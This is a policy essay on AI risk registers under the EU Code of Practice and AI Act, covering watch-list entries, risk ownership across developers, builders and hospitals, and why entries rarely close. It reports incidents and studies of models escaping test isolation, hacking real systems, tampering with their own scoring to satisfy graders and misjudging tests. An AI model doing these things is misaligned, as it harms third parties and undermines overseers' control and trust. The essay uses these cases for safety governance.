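| Range | 0.001% to 1% a year for at least 10,000 deaths; no central estimate |
| Reason for the width | Experts disagree about whether a model would try, and about whether it could keep itself running outside |
| Assumptions | Models under test have no internet access; test behaviour resembles ordinary behaviour |
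| Would raise the estimate | Any unprompted attempt to leave a test environment |
| Would lower it | 1,000 realistic test runs with no attempt and no sign that the model recognised them as tests |
| Interim controls | Limits on outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights; weekly check of the test network |
| Promote to full entry if | Staff confirm one attempt, or researchers develop a reliable test |
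| Drop if | Scientists outside the company agree that the risk is negligible; keep the reason on file |
| Owner | Head of internal security |
| Next review | 1 June 2026, or earlier with any new version |

The reason the range is wide suggests what to do next. If the experts only lacked data, more tests might narrow the range. But if they disagree about the mechanism, the same test result might not change any of their estimates, and the company would first need to ask them what evidence would change their minds.

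Staff do not wait for a disaster before revising the entry, because years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose they initially give equal weight to the lowest and highest estimates, and the highest is 1% a year. Even at that rate, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, so after ten such years the weight on the highest estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

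Early signs are much more informative. Suppose the model would try to leave its test environment once in 1,000 runs if the highest estimate is right, and once in 100,000 runs if the lowest is right. The weight on the highest estimate falls to about 27% if 1,000 runs produce no attempt, and rises to about 98% if they produce at least one. These figures depend on an assumed link between attempts in a test and disasters outside it, so the entry should list that link among its assumptions.

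### How new risks reach the register

Staff can find many risks by reading, but mostly ones that somebody else has already described. For Measure 3.1 of the Code, signatories can use literature reviews, incident databases, market analysis, checks for tampering with training data, and interviews with experts or members of the public. They must also take account of relevant information from bodies such as the AI Office and its Scientific Panel.

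Testers look for the remaining risks through open-ended red-teaming, in which they try to make the model cause trouble without keeping to a list of known risks. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long texts. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training, but such a model can also learn from documents that the user supplies. Removing dangerous material from the training data, as Anthropic has partly done, would not prevent this. Such a discovery changes the causes in an existing entry and can make its safeguards look much weaker.

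Campos and colleagues want outside testers to take part and to have enough expertise, time and access. They also want developers to promise not to suppress the testers' findings. The review should become more thorough as a finding proves to be serious, which keeps the register from filling up with every strange answer a tester sees.

Poorly understood risks can also be recorded through incidents. The Code also covers near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and Astra's results as its two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning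 behaviour from the previous six months.

Most odd behaviour never reaches a risk register. Anthropic's February report describes an AI monitor that checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude makes for more than 90% of staff. It flags around 10,000 items a week. Other models filter out false alarms and summarise the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic also says that its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to ration time, but a poorly understood risk often has no clear path yet. A one-line note on each case that staff decide not to pursue would at least help someone notice when similar cases recur.

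Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or joint estimates with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

The water company entry shows how much these assumptions matter. The model could handle hacking tasks of 10 hours, and the company had no adequate safeguards for a model that could handle 16. If that length doubles every eight months, as Britain's AI Security Institute first estimated, models would reach 16 hours in about five and a half months. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the institute's revised estimate, they would reach it in a little over three. Recent models have exceeded even the faster trend. A review every three months could therefore come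 too late, so the review date should be based on the forecast.

OpenAI treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it, so a forecast should probably start somewhat above the latest test result. The Code's safety margin is also supposed to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. A company can only check that accuracy if it keeps its old forecasts in the entry instead of overwriting them.

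### Do speculative entries crowd out present harms?

A company that spends its meetings on runaway models may have less time for harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, fraud and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Ranking both in a single list makes this worse. If a present harm kills five people a year, it is 50 times larger than the lowest estimate for a runaway model (0.1 expected deaths a year) and 20 times smaller than the highest (100). Whichever estimate the company picks, it will rank one of the two lower on evidence that nobody can defend.

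Anthropic covers a few catastrophic risks in its risk reports and has separate teams for present harms such as self-harm. This protects present harms from unfair comparison with catastrophic risks only if those teams have their own budget and senior staff to answer for them.

A watch list also takes little staff time until a company promotes an entry. Reviewing 20 speculative entries four times a year, at half a day per entry, takes 40 working days. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most single risks, so a year of reviews for the whole list would take about as long as two rounds of testing.

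The opposite objection is that registers favour whatever people can measure. OpenAI's measurement criterion does so explicitly, and its demotion of nuclear weapons is an example. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area with few open problems in their survey may be one that nobody understands well enough to state the problems. Similarly, a register with 40 entries on hacking and one on loss of control may mostly reflect which risks have good tests.

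This bias can also lead to the neglect of present harms. Political persuasion by AI is already possible, but its effect on an election is very hard to measure, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Some future risks, such as more capable hacking, have comparatively good tests. The two objections therefore do not simply divide people by whether they worry about the present or the future.

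There is still a good argument for a measurement criterion, because without a measure, no threshold can trigger a safeguard and nobody can show that the safeguard works. An entry that reads "loss of control: under review" for three years could reassure a board without making anyone safer. Requiring an interim control, a research task and a review date for every unmeasured entry would solve much of this problem. Dropping entries after a period without progress would not, because it would reward the company for neglecting them. The stricter rule from Campos and colleagues is safer here, even if it makes the watch list longer than most managers would like.

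## Who owns a risk when others build on the model?

In the invented entry for an attack on a water company, one owner is a manager at a cloud provider who has agreed to check customers' identities. If the checks stop, the developer's staff may not find out for weeks. Many entries for a general-purpose model also depend on outsiders. Some are builders, companies that make products with someone else's model (the AI Act's term is "downstream providers"). Others are deployers, organisations that use those products in their work.

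### Four roles inside the developer

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and describes a standard way to fill them. A company that uses the standard arrangement is presumed to comply, though it can choose another.

| Role | What it involves | Who fills it in the standard arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee |
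| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the research or products that create the risk, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who runs none of that business |
| Assurance | Reporting to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

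It can make sense to make the head of product responsible for a risk, even though that person gains from an early release. The head of product can delay the release or move engineers to work on a safeguard, which a risk officer usually can't do.

If the chief risk officer owned the water company entry instead, the same person would estimate the residual risk, decide that 0.08% a year was acceptable, and report to the board on how well the company was managing it. If the estimate was too low, few people would have both the information and a reason to find the mistake. The head of product could treat the risk as somebody else's problem and keep pressing for a release date.

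By this standard, the invented entry has the wrong owner. The head of cyber safety belongs in the support and monitoring role, and the owner should be whoever runs the product that criminals could misuse. However, the head of cyber safety suspended the cloud route when the risk exceeded the tolerance, and a product manager might have been slower. Measure 8.1 does not settle who can stop a release if the owner objects, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies' own frameworks are also unclear on this. The entry could name the person who can overrule the owner.

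All four roles concern the developer's own organisation. In recital (e) of the Code, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees, builders and companies that modify the model, possibly through agreements to share information. They make a firmer commitment in Measure 9.1, to help these companies report serious incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

### What the developer has to tell a builder

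Article 53 of the AI Act covers all general-purpose models, including less advanced ones. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

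Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets out the minimum information that a model's provider must give to those who build on it. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, number of parameters and licence, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. A builder could use this information to connect the model to a product, but not to fill in a hazard log, because it does not include known failures, safeguards or test results. Under Article 53, the test results go into separate documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request.

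A provider that supplied only the listed items might therefore fall short of the general standard, which covers limitations. But a builder would first have to realise that something was missing, which is hard when nobody has mentioned the failure.

### When responsibility moves

Article 25 covers responsibility for high-risk systems, so it will matter most once those rules apply, from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Under the version in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

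- puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it has to cooperate with the new one. Since July, this has explicitly included sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, where relevant. Annex XII leaves out most of these. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

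Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. In July, lawmakers added AI models to the list of parts. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Article 25 does not set a penalty.

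### When a modifier becomes the provider

Builders often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this makes the builder the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

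A modifier may not know that figure, and Annex XII does not require the provider to disclose it. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the cutoff for models with systemic risk is instead a third of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. For other models it is a third of 10^23, the threshold that the Commission's guidelines use to identify a general-purpose model.

| Original model | Modifier becomes the provider above |
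|---|---|
| Systemic risk, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^25 |
| Systemic risk, computation unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk, computation unknown | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

The first two rows could describe the same model, so a developer that kept the model's training computation secret could lower the threshold for its customers sixfold.

The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider is responsible for anticipating smaller modifications. An entry such as "a customer trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests" therefore belongs in the original provider's register.

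Computation is a poor measure of this danger because removing a model's refusals takes far less training than building the model did. A run of 10^22 operations would be one two-thousandth of the first threshold in the table. The Commission seems unlikely to accept the argument that removing refusals significantly changes the systemic risk and so makes the modifier a provider at any level of computation, because the FAQ describes the one-third test as the specific circumstance in which modifiers become providers.

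A modifier that crosses the threshold mostly has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The test still appears to apply. The Commission's page on Article 53, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, links to the 2025 guidelines, and the FAQ repeats the one-third figure. The test could change, because the guidelines are not legally binding and the Commission expects to adapt its approach as technology develops. The threshold of 10^25 operations is also under review, and the fallback figure in the second row would change with it.

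A company that builds a model into its product without modifying it does not normally become the model's provider. Sobande (2025), in *GPAI with Systemic Risks*, tells medical device makers that they will take on systemic-risk obligations if they integrate a model with systemic risk. This conflicts with the guidelines, under which the developer remains the model's provider and the device maker may be the provider of the system.

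A small company could easily miss one exception. If an American company builds a product on a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU market, then sells that product to a French hospital, it counts as the model's provider in the EU. It may then have to meet duties written for the world's largest AI companies.

### Parts designed before anyone knows the car

Car manufacturers have a method for parts whose use the supplier doesn't know in advance. For example, a company often designs a chip before any manufacturer has ordered it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

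The supplier starts by assuming a use, for example that the chip will control a power-steering motor. It then works out what the chip must do to be safe in that role, and what the rest of the car must do. The requirements on the rest of the car are called assumptions of use. For example, the car might have to keep the chip below 125°C and include a separate circuit that cuts the motor's power within 20 milliseconds if the chip stops responding.

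The supplier tests the chip against its own requirements and passes the assumptions on to the manufacturer, usually in a safety manual. The manufacturer then checks each assumption against the real car. If the cut-off circuit takes 50 milliseconds, somebody has to change the circuit, change the chip, or show that 50 milliseconds is still safe.

A model provider could copy much of this. It could choose a few likely uses, test the model for each one, and state the conditions under which the results hold. For a medical use, the conditions might be that the notes are in English, the patients are adults, and a nurse sees each patient before acting on the model's advice, all of which a builder could check.

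The method works less well for models in several ways:

- **Strength of the promise.** If its assumptions hold, the chip supplier can state how often the chip will fail dangerously. A model provider can't do the same for medical advice, because the error rate depends on the patients, the wording of the notes and the instructions that the builder adds. The builder has to test the finished product, whatever the provider has already tested.
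- **Stability.** A chip stays the same once it is in a car, while a provider can update a model that builders reach through an online connection.
- **Confirmation.** A chip supplier can discuss its assumptions with each manufacturer. Many users of a model only click to accept standard terms, which is no evidence that they have checked anything.
- **Deliberate misuse.** A criminal will ignore any condition the provider states, so assumptions of use can't be the main control for an entry such as the attack on the water company.

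A ban in a usage policy also differs from an assumption of use. If a policy prohibits medical triage, a builder learns that the provider offers no safety argument for it. An assumption of use specifies what the builder has to do for the provider's safety argument to hold.

### A triage assistant in a hospital

Suppose a software company with 30 employees pays for access to a frontier model, uses it to build a triage assistant, and sells the assistant to 40 hospitals. An emergency nurse types in a patient's symptoms, the assistant suggests one of five urgency levels, and the nurse decides. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the company will need an Article 9 risk management process for the assistant.

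Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more of either than others in the chain. The principle also applies to organisations that could develop the capability, so they can't avoid a task by choosing not to learn about it.

| Entry | Model provider | Software company | Hospital | Owner |
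|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the assistant's connection to get help with a cyberattack | Filters requests, monitors accounts | Blocks requests unrelated to triage | Protects staff logins | Model provider |
| The assistant rates heart attacks without chest pain as minor | Discloses known weaknesses | Tests real cases, adds fixed rules for warning signs | Reports misrated patients | Software company |
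| Busy nurses accept ratings without checking | Can do little | Displays the reasons for each rating | Trains staff, spot-checks decisions | Hospital |
| The service fails during a shift | Restores the model | Alerts hospitals | Switches to a paper procedure | Hospital |
| A model update changes the ratings | Announces the update, keeps the old version available | Retests before switching | Reports unexpected ratings | Nobody can control it alone |

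The last entry is the hardest to assign. Suppose each hospital sees 10 patients a day who need urgent care. The current version of the model rates 2% of them too low, the new version would rate 5% too low, and nurses catch four out of five of these mistakes. Over 30 days, the average number of urgent patients each hospital misses would rise from 1.2 to 3.

The hospital would struggle to notice the change. Even with the old version, it would miss three or more patients in about one month out of eight, so a month with three misses would not stand out. The model provider might not notice either, because the same update could improve the model's score on a general medical benchmark.

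The software company could find the problem before it affected any patients by testing both versions on past urgent cases. If it had 1,000 on file, the old version would rate about 20 too low and the new one about 50. But the company would have to know about the update in advance and be able to keep using the old version while it tested the new one. If it could do neither, the 40 hospitals together would miss about 72 more urgent patients a month.

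The three organisations could share an entry like this one:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A model update lowers the urgency ratings of some patients |
| Model provider | Gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available for 90 days |
| Software company | Reruns the 1,000 cases and does not switch if the new version rates more than 30 too low |
| Hospital | Reports misrated patients within a day and can return to nurse-only triage |
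| Coordinator | The software company's head of clinical safety |
| Status | Open until all three have accepted their tasks in writing |

The software company is the natural coordinator because it has contracts with both of the others and will be the system's provider under the Act. But it can't force a large developer to give notice of model changes. Article 53 requires model providers to keep their documentation up to date but sets no notice period. If the developer's standard terms allow updates at any time, the entry stays open, and the software company has to decide whether to sell the assistant anyway.

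If the hospital's own staff, rather than the software company, set up a general-purpose chatbot to do triage, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. It would also have to do the retesting itself. The chatbot's developer would have to disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

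The records needed to investigate an accident would also be split among the three organisations. If a patient died after a wrong rating, the hospital would have the medical file, the software company the text it sent to the model, and the model provider its own logs. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a company that reaches a model through an online connection typically can't see the provider's logs. He also finds no duty for suppliers to help investigate a serious incident beyond what Article 25 and the contracts under it require.

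### Models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can't monitor or withdraw these copies or filter their outputs, so it can't own any safeguard that depends on those controls.

The developer can still own the decision to publish and the tests that come before it. In the water company entry, filters provided most of the reduction in risk from 0.8% to 0.08% a year. An attacker could avoid those filters by using the published weights, as with a stolen copy, so the residual risk would be close to 0.8%, eight times the developer's tolerance. The entry's owner would have to refuse publication, since nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded.

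Someone might remove the refusals from a published model and share the altered copy. Under the one-third test, this person would probably not become its provider, because the training run would be too small. The original developer should have anticipated the change but could do nothing about the copy. The website hosting the copy could delete it, and a cloud company could close the account of someone using it for crime. Under Barrett and colleagues' principle, these companies should own those controls. But under the Commission's guidelines, hosting someone else's model does not make a website its provider.

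Builders may also receive less information about these models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53 unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 25 has a similar exemption for open-source tools and components, but not for general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25 requires a developer that publishes weights to have a written agreement with every company that uses them in a high-risk system, including companies it does not know about, and it is unclear how this could work.

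For the triage assistant, though, published weights would prevent unexpected updates, because the software company would have its own copy and decide when to change it. But the company would then have to watch for newly discovered flaws, install any fixes itself, and run its own filters and monitoring.

### Can a table settle who does what?

Cloud computing companies publish tables that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Typically, the cloud company protects the buildings and machines, and customers look after their own passwords and settings. The hospital table above applies the same idea to an AI model.

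Article 25 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office draw up voluntary model contract terms for providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers. Schnurr recommends that these terms list, for each of the Act's duties, what information suppliers should share and how they should share it. For risk management, suppliers would describe their product's intended purpose, the types of risk they have identified, their safeguards and the scope of their tests. They would publish general information, share sensitive information under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party. They would also announce updates without waiting for a request.

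Such a table needs a complete list of parts and suppliers, and there is still no standard format for that list. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for "AI bills of materials", which would list a system's components.

Schnurr also suggests that suppliers' duties under Article 25 apply only to those with a direct contract with the system's provider concerning that system, and that suppliers be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. He argues that without these limits, rules for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services whose owners never expected a high-risk use. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

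The main objection is that suppliers could use their terms to pass the risk to whoever knows least about it. Schnurr answers that a supplier could not rely on such a term if it had marketed its product for high-risk uses or had otherwise known about and accepted those uses. This would apply to a developer that advertises to hospitals, but it would be less effective against one that has thousands of customers in health care and avoids asking what they do.

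The limit to direct contracts creates a similar weakness when the software company buys access to the model through a cloud provider. The company's contract is then with the cloud provider, which would have to get answers from the developer under a separate contract that Article 25 barely addresses. Schnurr considers this chain of contracts more practical than separate agreements with every supplier, and he may be right for products with dozens of suppliers. But the model affects almost every rating the triage assistant gives, so a direct agreement with the developer would be worth the trouble.

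A builder may also have to accept a task without the information to do it. Sobande advises makers of medical devices to treat AI companies as critical suppliers, request their risk evaluations and monitoring arrangements, and add safeguards where the documents have gaps. A large manufacturer might get those documents, but a company with 30 employees probably has little influence over a frontier developer. Schnurr acknowledges that differences in power and information can prevent the parties from solving such problems by contract, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident.

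Developers can reasonably object that if every customer could ask for anything, responding would be expensive and urgent requests could get lost among speculative ones. Details of unfixed vulnerabilities could also help attackers. Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the risk of the finished system, the more its buyer should be entitled to ask. On this basis, the software company could ask a lot about the model and very little about the program that formats its reports.

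Railway engineers keep a condition open until its recipient has accepted it. A table for AI could count acceptance only if the recipient has received the information it needs and can act on it. A task that a small builder accepted by clicking on standard terms would then remain with the developer.

An agreement can't cover a supplier that doesn't know it is one. If the triage assistant looks up drug guidance on a public website while a nurse is using it, the website affects the advice, but its owner doesn't know that a hospital depends on the site. Schnurr considers written agreements infeasible for connections that a system makes only while it is running. The software company could limit the assistant to a short list of sources that it has checked, and own the risk from those sources itself.

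## Why are entries so hard to close?

In the water company example, the developer still had to install a new filter on the cloud route and repeat its jailbreak tests. Once every control is in place and has passed its tests, a railway engineer would close the entry. For a general-purpose model, closing it would usually be a mistake, because the evidence behind the decision can go out of date even if the company changes nothing.

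Developers publish little of their internal registers, so outsiders can't count how many entries a company has closed or reopened. But Anthropic and OpenAI both had to revisit earlier conclusions in the summer of 2026, and they disclosed enough to show how that happens.

### Uses and routes that nobody listed

The Sheffield train's stated use kept its list of hazards finite. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature. Some researchers have listed the harms in a single setting, such as mental health or deepfakes, and the American standards agency NIST suggests "use-case profiles" that give guidance for one sector at a time. A developer can use these to find more causes, but not to show that it has found all of them, as closing the entry would require.

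A developer can also overlook a route to its own models. In May 2025 Anthropic began running filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, this traffic came to about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning.

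Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

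That is probably right, but the check could have missed an attacker working for a vendor. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a role testing the safeguards would have been enough. Their transcripts would be among the 378 deliberate attempts, of which staff read 30. Finding nothing concerning in a random sample of 30 is consistent with more than 30 concerning transcripts among the 378.

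Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", because its first Risk Report had not considered platforms where its filters weren't running. The filters may have worked as well as the tests suggested where they were running, and an engineer who read only the test results would have had good reason to close the entry. Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely to have other unknown gaps of this kind. Staff could therefore close one narrow entry after fixing this gap, but they also had a reason to raise the risk estimate in a broader one.

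### Models that gain abilities and attackers who adapt

A model's abilities can grow after release even if its weights stay the same. A customer might connect it to a program that scans networks for flaws, or run it more often. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts, going from 10 attempts to 50 raises the chance of at least one success from 40% to 92%. An attacker can usually tell which attempt worked, so the extra attempts are worth paying for, and they get cheaper as computing prices fall.

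Further training can change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment, tamper with its own scoring, and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

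The researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, and another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Still, a customer who trains a model on badly designed tasks could produce a milder version of the effect, and the original developer's test results would not reveal it.

Attackers cause a different problem because they look for whatever the engineers missed, whereas a plastic particle jammed the Desborough lock switch by chance. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers can construct inputs that produce the results they choose.

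Even a successful defence can reopen an entry. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) describes activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyber operations. It used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards where appropriate. But once a filter has been strengthened, the old jailbreak results no longer describe it, and someone has to run the tests again.

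The cases in that report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, on illicit distillation (training another model to imitate Claude's answers), involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. But they suggest that a company shouldn't close entries for its less capable models just because it has released better ones.

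### What 300 clean trials can prove

A developer might hope to close an entry by testing a safeguard many times. If the safeguard fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

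| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures that would allow in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Aviation has the same problem. Showing by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers avoid this by relying on the design's structure, as RAIB did with the Sheffield train's door. Nobody can yet do this for the model itself, because nobody can work out from its weights everything it will do. Developers can sometimes do it for the ordinary software around the model, such as the network rules that isolate a test.

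The 1% limit is also too low if the trials resemble each other. Testers might reach 300 trials by running 30 prompts ten times each. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they have only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could be nearly 10%.

Attackers don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one in every thousand wordings of a request gets past a filter. Testers who try 300 wordings at random have about a 26% chance of finding one that works. A criminal who finds one can keep using it and share it with others. For those people the filter fails close to 100% of the time, even though the average failure rate across all wordings is still 0.1%.

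Rare failures turn up when there are enough runs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) counts 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had unintended access to the internet, and three incidents in which they hacked real websites. If these counts are right, there was about one incident per 47,000 runs, and a test of 300 such runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including one.

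### Tests that stop being informative

Entries are also hard to close when the tests behind them are saturated, because saturated tests can't detect further gains in ability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August report on an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured such gains.

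In February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the company's threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR found that the February rating for this risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had agreed, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed.

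Tests also lose value when a model recognises them, and experience after release can only partly make up for this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence only if somebody would have noticed an incident. The office of US congressman Greg Casar later pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's test incidents, in April 2026, had gone undetected for roughly three months.

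The letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) also describes the opposite mistake. Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing some software would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Developers usually worry that a model will behave well only because it believes it is being tested. Here the model did harm partly because of that belief, so testers can't assume that recognised tests make a model look safer than it is.

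### Copies and successors

Scrapping a train ends its hazard log, and withdrawing a model should end its entries too, unless the developer has published the weights and other people are still using copies. The risk from those copies can rise as tools improve and the controls stay the same. The entry's owner can only watch how people use the model and warn those who might be harmed. Distillation creates a similar problem for models with unpublished weights, because someone else's model can gain some of their abilities even if nobody steals the weights.

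When a developer releases a new model, the question in each scenario comes up again. Anthropic issued a separate risk update, with its own dated changelog, in April 2026, between its February and August reports, because it had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Issuing the update was better than waiting for the next scheduled report, but a reader has to combine three documents to follow one risk through six months.

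The threshold for a risk can also change. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, but since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report finds that Anthropic's models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold.

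Anthropic says that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but objects that the wording no longer covers other ways a model could help. Both may be right, but if a register held only the current threshold, a reader could not tell whether the risk had stayed below the threshold or the threshold had changed. An entry should show results under both the old and new wording for at least one review. Anthropic's policy has changed again since then, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

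### The isolated test that wasn't

Before July 2026, "models under test can't reach outside systems" might have looked like one of the easiest entries to close, because isolating a computer from the internet is ordinary engineering and staff can check the isolation.

That month, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Any of these signs would have been a reason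 to reopen the entry.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, then updated the same page on 29 July and 26 August. Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on 23 July and found the incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. In those cases, a third-party test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, so no breakout was needed. Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

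One company's accident led another to find a problem that the second company's monitoring had missed. The EU Code already treats a serious incident involving a similar model as a reason to update a Model Report. The July incidents suggest reading "similar" broadly, because the two companies' models escaped by different routes but both incidents involved the same assumption.

The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report. This risk category is the successor to February's sabotage threat model. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it was less certain of them. Claude Mythos 5, which reviewed the draft at Anthropic's request, reported that senior staff had argued on both sides. thezvi disputes several of Anthropic's arguments but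 agrees with the new rating because he thinks the whole analysis is too uncertain to justify a lower one.

This is a sensible reason to reopen an entry. A company that waited for proof that its estimate was wrong would not have changed the rating.

### Accepted until a date

If most entries can't close, a register needs other statuses. The railway's four statuses are meant for entries that move towards closure and normally stay closed. The table below lists suggested statuses for general-purpose models.

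| Status | What it means | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has decided what to do | A decision |
| Restricted | The risk is too high, so the company has limited the model while it works on controls | The controls are in place and pass their tests |
| Accepted until a date | The residual risk is within the tolerance under listed conditions | The date passes, or a condition fails |
| Inherited | The company relies on its acceptance of an earlier model | The earlier acceptance ends, or someone finds a relevant difference |
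| Watch list | There is no reliable measure yet | Staff promote the entry or document why they dropped it |
| Retired | The company has withdrawn the model and knows of no copies elsewhere | Someone finds a copy |
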